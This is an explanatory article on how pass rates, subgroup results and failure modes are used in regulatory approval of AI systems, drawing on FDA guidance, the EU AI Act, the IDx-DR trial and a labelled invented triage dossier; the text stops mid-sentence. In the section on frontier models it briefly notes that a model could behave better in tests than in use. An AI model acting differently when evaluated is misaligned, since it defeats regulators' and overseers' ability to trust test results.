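# Pass-rate testing of AI systems for regulatory approval: what accuracy and failure rates can show

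## What a pass-rate dossier contains and who asks for one

Before an AI system enters use, an evaluator can judge it by pass-rate testing, which means running it on many test cases, comparing each answer with one that experts accept as correct, and reporting the share of cases the system passed. The evaluator may work for the developer, a hospital or an independent laboratory. If the product needs official permission, the developer submits the pass rate to a regulator as part of an approval dossier, the evidence the regulator uses to decide whether to allow the system's use.

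A pass-rate dossier might open with an overall pass rate, such as 98%, and then list the known ways the system fails. Specialists disagree about how much a regulator may conclude from that. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much harm a useful product may cause, but much of it depends on choices the evaluator made before calculating the pass rate.

### From intended use to written report

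The work starts with a statement of intended use, which specifies what the system does, for which people, on what equipment and under how much human supervision. It determines which cases are relevant. A developer who offers software for adult chest X-rays does not have to give the regulator evidence about children, but may not sell the software for use on them.

Next the evaluator chooses the cases. The full set of cases, together with the rule for judging each answer, is the test suite. Cases can come from archived records, newly recruited patients, experts who write them by hand or a simulator. A product's operational profile is how often each kind of case occurs in actual use, and the pass rate on a suite that matches this profile estimates performance in use. But such a suite contains very few edge cases, the rare or extreme inputs and situations that still lie within the intended use.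 If a certain emergency occurs once in 5,000 cases, a realistic suite of 2,000 will probably contain no example of it. Evaluators therefore add edge cases on purpose, and the overall pass rate then no longer describes ordinary use. Statisticians call any difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use a distribution shift. It can also arise later, when a hospital buys a new scanner or a disease changes.

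The evaluator also notes features that some cases share, such as a patient group, a site or a type of input, and can score the cases with a common feature separately as a subgroup. The developers must not see the test cases while they build the system, because a model tuned on those cases can score well without being good at the task.

Before the run, the evaluator fixes a reference standard and a pass criterion. The reference standard is the answer that counts as correct for each case, such as a biopsy result or the majority opinion of a panel of physicians. The pass criterion is how close to that answer the system has to come. Both leave room for judgement. When physicians on a panel disagree, some of the system's apparent failures, and some of its apparent passes, are really errors in the standard. The criterion also affects the result. If software sorts patients into three levels of urgency,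 an evaluator who accepts an answer one level too cautious will report a higher pass rate than one who requires an exact match, even when both score the same answers.

The evaluator then runs the system on the test cases and records its exact version, because a later version may behave differently. A generative system, which writes text or produces images, can give a different answer each time it receives the same input, so the evaluator has to decide how many attempts to make per case and whether nine good answers out of ten count as a pass. Software scores answers that are numbers or labels, and human graders score free text. The pass rate is the share of test cases on which the system met the stated pass criterion.

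Analysts then read through the failures and group them into failure modes. A failure mode is a recurring way in which the system fails, described well enough to recognise the next instance. For a medical chatbot, "ignores a symptom that the patient mentions after the first paragraph" gives a tester something to look for, whereas "misunderstood the patient" would cover nearly every error and help nobody spot the next one. Some failures fit no group, and an honest analyst leaves them ungrouped.

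The written report gives the pass rate, the subgroup results and the failure modes. It should also give a confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. Some developers also build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, in which the pass rate is one piece of evidence among several. A dossier may also contain a plan for post-approval monitoring, which means recording failures and performance figures after the system enters use.

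### An invented dossier of 2,000 cases

In a hypothetical example, a company has built a system that reads patients' messages to a clinic and marks each one as an emergency, as needing a same-day appointment, or as routine. Three physicians read every test message without seeing the system's answer, and their majority opinion is the reference standard. The system passes a case if its answer matches the majority's. It passes 1,960 of 2,000 cases, or 98%.

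| Part of the test suite | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common variations | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Unusual but expected cases | 800 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Rare and hazardous cases | 400 | 24 | 6.0% |
| Whole suite | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |

The company's analysts then sort the same 40 failures by the way in which the system went wrong.

| Failure mode | Failures |
|---|---|
| The urgent symptom comes late in a long message about something else | 20 |
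| The system misreads a dose or another quantity | 10 |
| The sender writes on behalf of another person, and the system takes the sender for the patient | 6 |
| No shared mode: each failure is unlike any other | 4 |

The company devoted a fifth of its 2,000 test messages to rare and hazardous cases because a realistic sample would have contained so few of them. The suite is therefore not a random sample of the messages the clinic will receive. If it were, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 2.6%.

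### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance that the FDA issued on 7 January 2025, describes in detail the evidence the agency wants for AI. The guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027. Even the final version would not be binding, since FDA guidance consists of recommendations and a company may satisfy the law in another way.

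The recommendations closely follow the steps of a pass-rate test, and at nearly every step FDA asks for more than the score. When choosing cases, the company should describe the controls that keep test data separate from development. FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the data used to build the model. It considers a single site generally inadequate and gives three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate. A company that uses synthetic cases has to explain how it made them and why they suit the purpose.

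The company should describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, which FDA defines as the "best available representative truth" about each case. If clinicians supplied the answers, FDA asks how many there were, what qualifications they held, what information they saw and how much they differed. In the invented dossier, the company would report how often the three physicians disagreed. A 98% pass rate would look odd if they agreed on 90% of messages.

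The company should also set its success criteria before the study and justify them, along with the sample size, on clinical grounds. The agency sets no single pass mark for all devices, so each threshold depends on the company's justification. The agency also asks the company to report any difference between the tested and released versions, so that reviewers can tell whether anyone adjusted the model after seeing the test data.

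FDA puts particular weight on subgroups. Its draft warns that acceptable performance in some groups "may mask lower performance in other subgroups", and recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and make of equipment, among other factors. The invented dossier divides its cases only by rarity and hazard, so an FDA reviewer would ask about the missing subgroup results before getting to the 40 failures.

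FDA expects more than a single percentage. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by Yoo and Bailey, lists measures that the agency named in its draft guidance. They include sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the device correctly flags), specificity (the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears) and predictive values (how often a positive or a negative answer is right). These measures separate missed cases from false alarms, which a pass rate adds together. For devices that assist a clinician, the system's score on its own may be the wrong thing to measure. FDA describes reader studies as the usual primary evidence for AI that helps doctors read medical images. These studies compare doctors' interpretations with and without the device to show whether it improves their work.

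### What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law, though its main duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep that level consistent throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold, and the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose.

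Under Annex IV of the Act, a provider's technical documentation must describe its test procedures and the main characteristics of its test data, state the metrics and explain why they suit the system, and include test logs and dated, signed reports. It must also give the system's expected overall accuracy, its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, and the foreseeable unintended outcomes. That last item is the closest thing in the Act to a list of failure modes. The documentation must also include a plan for monitoring the system after it reaches the market. Road vehicles have separate rules, including UN rules for automated driving.

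Lawmakers have postponed these duties. Most were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. As of December 2026, a provider can prepare an Annex IV file, but the Act does not yet require it to hold one.

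### Approval, clearance, conformity assessment and waiver

News reports tend to call every kind of official permission an approval. The legal acts behind the word differ in what they require a developer to prove, and the differences affect how much testing a regulator has seen. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, sets out the American routes:

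- *Premarket approval* applies to high-risk devices. The manufacturer has to develop clinical evidence to support it.
- *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the statute, applies to most moderate-risk devices. FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, comparing intended use, technology and performance testing.
- *De Novo classification* is open to devices of low or moderate risk that are too novel for such a comparison.

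The Congressional Research Service put the number of cleared or otherwise authorised AI devices at about 1,450 in June 2026, mainly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most came through clearance, so the total does not mean that companies proved a low failure rate from scratch in 1,450 dossiers.

In conformity assessment, the European procedure, the provider shows that its system meets the requirements of the law. For many of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, it does this through an internal check, and for others an independent organisation called a notified body takes part. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, and no central agency approves the system on the basis of test scores.

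A temporary waiver lifts a requirement for a limited purpose or period, usually to let a company gather evidence. FDA's digital health pilot, TEMPO, is one example. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot collect data from actual use while exempt from premarket authorisation, and one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals also relies on a waiver. Taking part in such a pilot does not prove that a product has passed a regulator's review.

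### Whether FDA has authorised a generative device

After FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Several generative products hold a breakthrough designation, which gives a device closer attention from the agency during development but does not permit its sale.

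One product appears to contradict this. UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. In June 2026 its maker announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, as the law firm McGuireWoods reported. The database entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* confirms the clearance, with a finding of substantial equivalence on 23 December 2025. But FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model. It describes a conversation service and, separately, a calculation of insulin instructions from limits and rules that a healthcare provider sets for each patient. Probably a language model conducts the conversation while fixed rules compute the dose, and FDA does not count the result as a generative device, but the public record does not confirm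 this.

The UpDoc summary also shows that a permission need not rest on a pass rate. FDA entered "Not applicable" under clinical studies, and the evidence described in the summary consists of usability studies and software documentation. A pass rate does appear in the plan for future changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers such plans, which let a company make changes without a new submission if FDA has agreed to them in advance. UpDoc's maker committed to running automated software tests on every change and passing 100% of them. That is feasible because fixed dosing rules have one exact right output for each input, and a programmer can correct any error before release. The 98% in the invented dossier, by contrast, is an observed frequency for a system that its makers expect to keep failing at times.

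FDA doubts that the usual testing is enough for generative devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency considers it impractical to test every input such a device might receive. It is exploring a "competency-based" approach that draws on how clinicians earn their credentials. Benchmarking would come first, testing the device's medical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication outside the clinic. Clinical confirmation would follow, with evidence from real or clinically representative conditions, which could range from a study of past patient records to a randomised trial. MedTech Dive reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. None of this is policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled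 Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the discussion paper, states that the agency is not setting out even proposed expectations for evidence.

### Five views of the same dossier

Neither FDA nor the EU has laid down in general terms what a regulator should conclude from 1,960 passes and 40 failures. Five views compete:

- Good test results are sufficient grounds for approval, so long as the suite is sound and the system performs at least as well as the practice it would replace.
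- An average pass rate hides the failures that matter, and a regulator should look at who suffers them and how badly.
- Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, because the number of cases needed soon exceeds what anyone can run.
- Developers must explain their system's failures before approval, since a failure without a known cause may recur where no one has tested.
- Approval should be provisional, and its continuation should depend on evidence from use.

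## The view that good test results are sufficient grounds for approval

On this view, a regulator should judge whether a system works by how often it works, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. The 40 failures in the invented dossier still count against the system, but a regulator can compare its 2% failure rate with the alternative's without knowing what caused any of them.

Supporters also point out that withholding approval can harm patients, because the existing service makes mistakes too. If the clinic's staff misjudge 3% of messages and the software misjudges 2%, a regulator who holds the software back until someone can explain it leaves patients with the higher error rate.

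### Medicine without mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London gave an influential version of the argument in 2019. He argues that engineers can explain their decisions because they know the relevant causes fairly completely, and that doctors usually lack such knowledge. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, using models of loads and materials that are accurate to within known margins. People have come to regard that ability as the mark of an expert, and machine-learning models lack it because they find associations in data without accounting for causes. But doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain.

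He also argues that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but stopped early because the people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. A doctor's judgement is hard to inspect too, since it rests on associations that the doctor may be unable to state, and two equally qualified doctors may read the same facts differently.

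Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, extend the argument from drugs to people. Hospitals and licensing bodies let a surgeon operate without a theory of her cognition, relying on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw her licence. The fallacy in the title is treating knowledge of a model's internal workings as the decisive condition for using it. Such knowledge may not lead to better answers. They cite a clinical experiment that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well the model's answers dealt with those hazards.

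Both arguments support dropping the demand for a mechanism, but neither supports approval on a pass rate alone. London wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which its accuracy has been measured. He wants developers to test on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and then to run prospective trials against standard care, with endpoints that matter to patients. The invented dossier has one test suite and no comparison with standard care, so it would not meet his requirements.

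### The IDx-DR trial

London cites one trial when he sets out those requirements, the trial of IDx-DR, and it is probably the best model for this view. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. It reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease, without a doctor having to interpret the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

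*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind that decision. IDx, which made the software, paid for the trial, and FDA advised on its design. Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care practices. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. An outside contractor locked the software before the study began and prevented the company from accessing the images and results.

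Each participant then had a retinal scan and a second, more detailed set of photographs taken by a certified photographer. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output, and their grading was the reference standard. Of the 900 participants, 892 completed all the procedures, and 819 had both a grading and a result from the software.

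| Measure | Target set in advance | Observed | Estimate from the planned model (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The observed and modelled specificities differ because, partway through the study, the researchers recruited people with high blood sugar to find enough cases of disease. The model estimates what the specificity would have been without that step.

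The agency's decision summary, FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, is a useful check on the published paper. Innolitics, a medical-software firm, reproduces the text in its device database under the title *IDx-DR*. The summary has the same 173 and 556 correct answers and the same 819 participants as the paper, but it is inconsistent about the 73 people left out. In one place it gives the paper's figures of 40 with no usable grading and 33 with photographs the software could not use, and in another it gives 35 and 38. The discrepancy does not alter the main results.

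The paper reports that the system exceeded its targets, which is true of the best estimates. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends to 81.8%, below the 85% target, and the formal statistical test used lower thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that sensitivity was above 75% and weaker evidence that it was above 85%. For specificity, the whole interval lies above the target.

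The researchers also examined how much the missing participants could affect the results. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Of the 33 people whose photographs it rejected, 10 had the disease, and counting them as misses would lower the observed sensitivity to 83%. Counting them this way would be harsh, though, because clinics following the product's instructions would retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist.

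A nearly identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and participants who had not been selected in the way usual for laboratory studies. Supporters of this view see that as a reason to require better tests, not as evidence that regulators need something other than tests.

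In the trial, the software gave 729 correct answers out of 819, a pass rate of 89%, well below the 98% in the invented dossier. FDA could still conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks because it considered how the errors would affect patients. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case the software missed. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The software also caught all 16 participants with the most advanced form of the disease. If a system that sorts messages to a clinic marks a heart attack as routine, there may be no later chance to correct the error, so its developer can't cite the 89% as a precedent.

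FDA also asked for more than trial results. According to the text in Innolitics' database, the rules for this type of device require a hazard analysis, a full technical description of the algorithm, a training programme, and a protocol identifying software changes that could affect safety. The agency noted that the software analyses features of the disease that matter to retina specialists. Separate detectors look for haemorrhages and other visible lesions, and another algorithm combines their findings. FDA therefore had at least a partial account of how IDx-DR works. A defender of relying on test results can answer that most of the detectors are themselves neural networks, which are hard to explain, and that the 819 results would be just as good without the account. Not everyone would accept this for a system that works without a doctor. In a 2025 review of the arguments about explanation,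 Blackman found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against unexplained medical AI in general.

### Comparing the system with clinicians on the same cases

Whether a system does at least as well as current practice has to be measured, and the IDx-DR trial did not measure this directly. The paper compares the software's 87% sensitivity with figures of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists, but these come from earlier studies with other patients. The spread among them shows how much the comparison depends on which study is chosen.

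A paired comparison avoids this problem by giving the same cases to the system and to clinicians. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, for example, ophthalmologists read the same retinal photographs as the software, and an examination through dilated pupils served as the reference standard. The clinicians in such a study should be typical of those who do the work, and they should not sit on the panel that sets the right answers. They should also have the information they would normally have, because a nurse who can phone a patient back may do much better than one who sees only the message.

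Clinicians' confidence in their own judgement is a poor substitute for this measurement. London complains in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their performance on diagnostic and predictive tasks and undervalue statistical methods.

Suppose the company in the invented example asks clinicians who normally sort such messages to judge the same 2,000. The software fails on 40, as before, and the clinicians fail on 60, including 20 of the 40 that the software failed on.

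| | Clinicians pass | Clinicians fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software passes | 1,920 | 40 |
| Software fails | 20 | 20 |

The usual way to analyse such a table is McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired pass-or-fail results. It ignores the 1,920 messages that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong, since these give no information about which is better. That leaves 60 messages on which only one of them failed. If the software and the clinicians were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a software failure as a clinician failure, and the 60 would split roughly 30 to 30. The actual split is 20 to 40. The test statistic is

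(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. In other words, if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred such studies. The estimated advantage of the software is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.8 points. An analyst who wrongly treated the two sets of results as coming from unrelated messages would get a p-value of about 0.04, and so would understate the evidence for the software.

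The software and the clinicians both failed on the same 20 messages. If they made their mistakes independently, they would both fail on only about one message in the whole suite. Some messages must be hard for everyone, or else the physicians' panel gave the wrong answer and the software and clinicians were right.

McNemar's test counts every failure equally, which is its main weakness as a basis for approval. Suppose that 12 of the 20 messages on which only the software failed were emergencies it marked as routine. Of the 40 on which only the clinicians failed, suppose that 4 were missed emergencies and that the clinicians were too cautious on the other 36. The test statistic is still 6.67 in the software's favour, yet a clinic that switched to the software would miss eight more emergencies on these messages and make 28 fewer lesser errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much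 harm each kind of error does, which the test does not measure. Testing the missed emergencies separately gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the 12 to 4 split, so even 2,000 messages leave some doubt about whether the software is worse at recognising emergencies.

Defenders of the view can accept all this and ask for a better criterion, such as separate targets for missed emergencies and false alarms. The company could set these targets before the study, much as IDx did with sensitivity and specificity. The regulator would still judge measured performance, but it would have to decide in advance which errors matter most.

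### How far the drug analogy holds

The comparison with aspirin and lithium shows that a treatment can be worth using before anyone understands how it works. But the evidence regulators now expect for a new drug is different from a pass rate. In a typical late-stage trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment and then measure their health outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it, even without a theory of the mechanism.

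The IDx-DR trial, like most pass-rate tests, only scored the system's answers. The researchers did not assign participants to different care or follow them to see whether fewer lost their sight. A positive result can help prevent vision loss only if the patient then sees a specialist and receives treatment that works. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, reports that most of the evidence on AI for retinopathy comes from studies of diagnostic accuracy and not from trials of patient outcomes.

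Defenders reasonably reply that regulators often approve drugs without waiting for the outcome patients care about most. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that regulators in some areas of medicine approve most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for survival or illness, such as tumour growth in cancer or average blood sugar in diabetes. The practice has critics, but a correct diagnosis could serve as a surrogate in the same way.

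A surrogate is useful only to the extent that evidence connects it to health, however, and the pass rate cannot provide that evidence. Abràmoff and colleagues point to widespread evidence that early detection of retinopathy is effective, but say similar evidence is lacking for glaucoma and many other eye diseases. Equally accurate software for glaucoma would therefore give a regulator less reason to expect patients to benefit. The company in the invented example would need to show that sorting messages more accurately gets urgent patients seen sooner. It could do so by randomising clinics to use the software or not, since nothing about AI rules out a randomised trial.

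An approved tablet also keeps the active ingredient that patients took in the trial, and the manufacturer may not swap it for a better molecule. Software can change after approval, as IDx-DR has since 2018. A summary in Innolitics' database shows that the company sought clearance for modifications in 2021, relying on the original trial and stating that the changes did not affect clinical performance. Version 2.3 followed a year later and is the subject of FDA's *510(k) Summary K213037* (2022). For that version, according to Innolitics, the company ran a standalone test of the new algorithm against both the clinical reference standard and version 2.0. FDA's *TPLC* database, which tracks devices over their lifetime, lists two such clearances for the company.

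Defenders conclude from this history that the problem is manageable. A developer can lock each version and run the next one on stored cases, which is far quicker than repeating a drug trial. FDA can agree in advance which changes need a new submission, as it did with IDx-DR. But engineers learn more about the stored cases with each reuse, so new versions need at least some new cases, and somebody has to pay for their reference answers.

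### FDA-style approval as a model for AI

Some people want to apply the drug model well beyond medical devices. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing that the United States should create an FDA-like regime for AI deployed on a large scale. Others have proposed requiring licences to develop or release frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

Carpenter and Ezell, who examine what such a regime would need, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The regulator's power to refuse improves testing because firms run more tests and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A firm with other products in development also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

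Drug regulators can work this way because of conditions that built up over decades. They know what the product is and who makes it. They have a fairly good idea of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and established ways to measure how often it happens. They can usually tell when a company is running a trial, and insurers and pharmacies make it difficult to sell an unapproved drug widely.

Frontier models often do not meet these conditions. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. The firm that deploys a model may not be the one that built it, and may lack the information to test it properly. Some of the possible harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability, and testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined. A model could also behave better in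 tests than in use. Someone might steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials can be stored without causing harm.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of FDA-style approval for AI. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators had no power to block new drugs from sale. Review before sale was added in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as testing methods improved. Carpenter and Ezell expect that regulators could learn what they need to know from lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting, but they worry that the worst harms might happen before regulators have learned enough.

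Most of these difficulties shrink when a product has one narrow task. A regulator can say exactly what the message sorter is, who makes it and what it may get wrong. Konrad and colleagues propose extending this approach to general-purpose models by authorising each use separately and holding the deployer responsible for it. They argue that a model's ability on one task is a poor guide to its ability on another. In one field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks. But on a harder task beyond the AI's demonstrated ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. Under the proposal, a model with a high pass rate for sorting messages to a clinic would still need separate authorisation to answer them.

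### A six-part standard beside the pass rate

Konrad and colleagues agree with London that a regulator does not need an explanation of how a system works. However, they consider good test results necessary but not sufficient for approval. Their proposed standard, Verification Coverage, has six components and would accompany a performance score to show whether the people around a system can check and correct it. The invented dossier would do badly on this standard because it contains only test results.

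| Component | What the regulator asks | Invented dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of actual use falls within the authorised task? | No figure |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | Yes, in testing, by the physicians' panel |
| Monitoring maturity | Will anyone detect failures and changes in performance after release? | No plan |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible for this use? | Nobody named |
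| Contestability | Can the people affected obtain reasons and appeal? | No procedure |
| Revocation readiness | What would trigger withdrawal, and who would decide? | No triggers |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so one missing component blocks authorisation. A developer could not make up for a missing monitoring plan by raising the pass rate from 98% to 99%. An overall score of 1 would only allow the regulator to consider the system, and someone would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

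Some developers already supply parts of this. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 article, reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the software, and calls the arrangement exceptional. But a component that scores 1 may still be weak in practice, since an appeal procedure that merely meets the minimum gets the same score as a good one. The standard also sets no minimum accuracy, so the regulator would still need a test suite and a comparison with current practice.

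Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised, which found that the documents for only 62 (9%) included a prospective study for monitoring after release. They state that a gap of this kind would block authorisation under their standard. A regulator who applied the standard strictly would have to turn away most devices like these until their makers wrote a monitoring plan, including devices that do better than current practice. London's objection to waiting for explanations would then also apply to waiting for monitoring plans.

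## The view that an average pass rate hides the failures that matter

On this view, regulators are right to judge a system by testing it, but a single pass rate for the whole test suite is the wrong result to ask for. A 98% pass rate does not show who receives the wrong answers, how often an alarm is genuine, how much harm the errors do, or whether the system would give the same answers if someone ran the tests again.

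### Groups inside the average

In the invented dossier, the system fails on 6% of the rare and hazardous messages. Those messages make up only a fifth of the suite, so the easier ones bring the average failure rate down:

(0.4 × 0.5%) + (0.4 × 1.5%) + (0.2 × 6%) = 2%.

A reader of that dossier can at least see the three parts. If a report gives only the average, the reader can still work out how bad the result for a group might be. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, use a simple formula for the worst case:

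lowest possible group score = 1 − (1 − overall score) ÷ (group's share of the cases).

If 100 of the 2,000 messages, or 5%, came from patients writing in a second language, all 40 failures could be theirs, and their pass rate could be as low as 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 60%. For a group of 40 messages, it could be zero. Walston and colleagues apply the formula to a chest X-ray product whose sensitivity averaged 84% in published studies. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. The formula gives the extreme case. The real figure is probably much closer to the average, but the average alone isn't enough to establish this.

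Researchers have found large gaps in real products. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces in photographs as female or male. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

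| Program | Overall accuracy | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women appeared in 21% of the portraits but accounted for 61% to 72% of each program's errors. They made up only 4.4% of the people in one of the older collections. If Microsoft's program had kept the same error rate for each group, its overall accuracy on that collection's mix of people would have been about 98%. *Gender Shades* warns that a company could use such an overall figure to argue that its product was ready for the market. The programs date from 2017, so their error rates don't show how current products perform.

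An evaluator might well think to check results by sex and skin type, but Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked at groups that nobody had recorded. They examined a research model trained on a public collection of chest X-rays. It detected several conditions, including pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung partly collapses. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to one without it. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

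The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the missed cases were patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had probably learned, in part, to recognise the drain. Four-fifths of the pneumothorax images showed one, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was much worse at detecting untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal.

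Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this example quite extreme. In a milder one they also report, a model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Some gaps hardly matter, such as that of a third model, which did worst on degenerative joint disease when reading X-rays of bones and joints. The researchers thought this weakness was unlikely to affect patients because the disease is rarely an urgent or surprising finding.

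The FDA's draft guidance asks companies for subgroup results, but the public evidence rarely includes them. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the agency's public records on 903 AI devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Of the 505 devices for which companies had reported a clinical study, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 43.5% of 168 public summaries for devices authorised in 2024 gave even the sex of the people tested.

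Published studies are not much better. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies of commercial radiology products, of which 77 gave both the number of patients and the software's performance by sex, age or ethnicity. They found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to do so, or that a manufacturer's funding made a difference. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no public results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the products it reviewed that were approved in Japan. Regulators may have seen subgroup results that companies did not publish, so these counts show only what doctors and patients can check.

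Better reporting by age and sex would not have revealed the problem with chest drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) both argue that the groups on which a model fails often do not match the details that hospitals record. Some researchers therefore now use software to search for these groups.

### How often a positive answer is right

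Prevalence, the share of cases in which the condition of interest is present, greatly affects how far an alarm can be trusted. Suppose the message sorter marks 98% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of other messages unmarked (its specificity). If 1% of messages are emergencies, 10,000 messages divide as follows.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as an emergency | 98 | 198 | 296 |
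| Not marked | 2 | 9,702 | 9,704 |

The system is right about 9,800 of the 10,000 messages, or 98%. But of the 296 messages it marks as emergencies, only 98 are genuine, or about a third. That share is the positive predictive value. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are 99 times as many ordinary messages as emergencies, and even 2% of a very large group is a lot of messages. In general,

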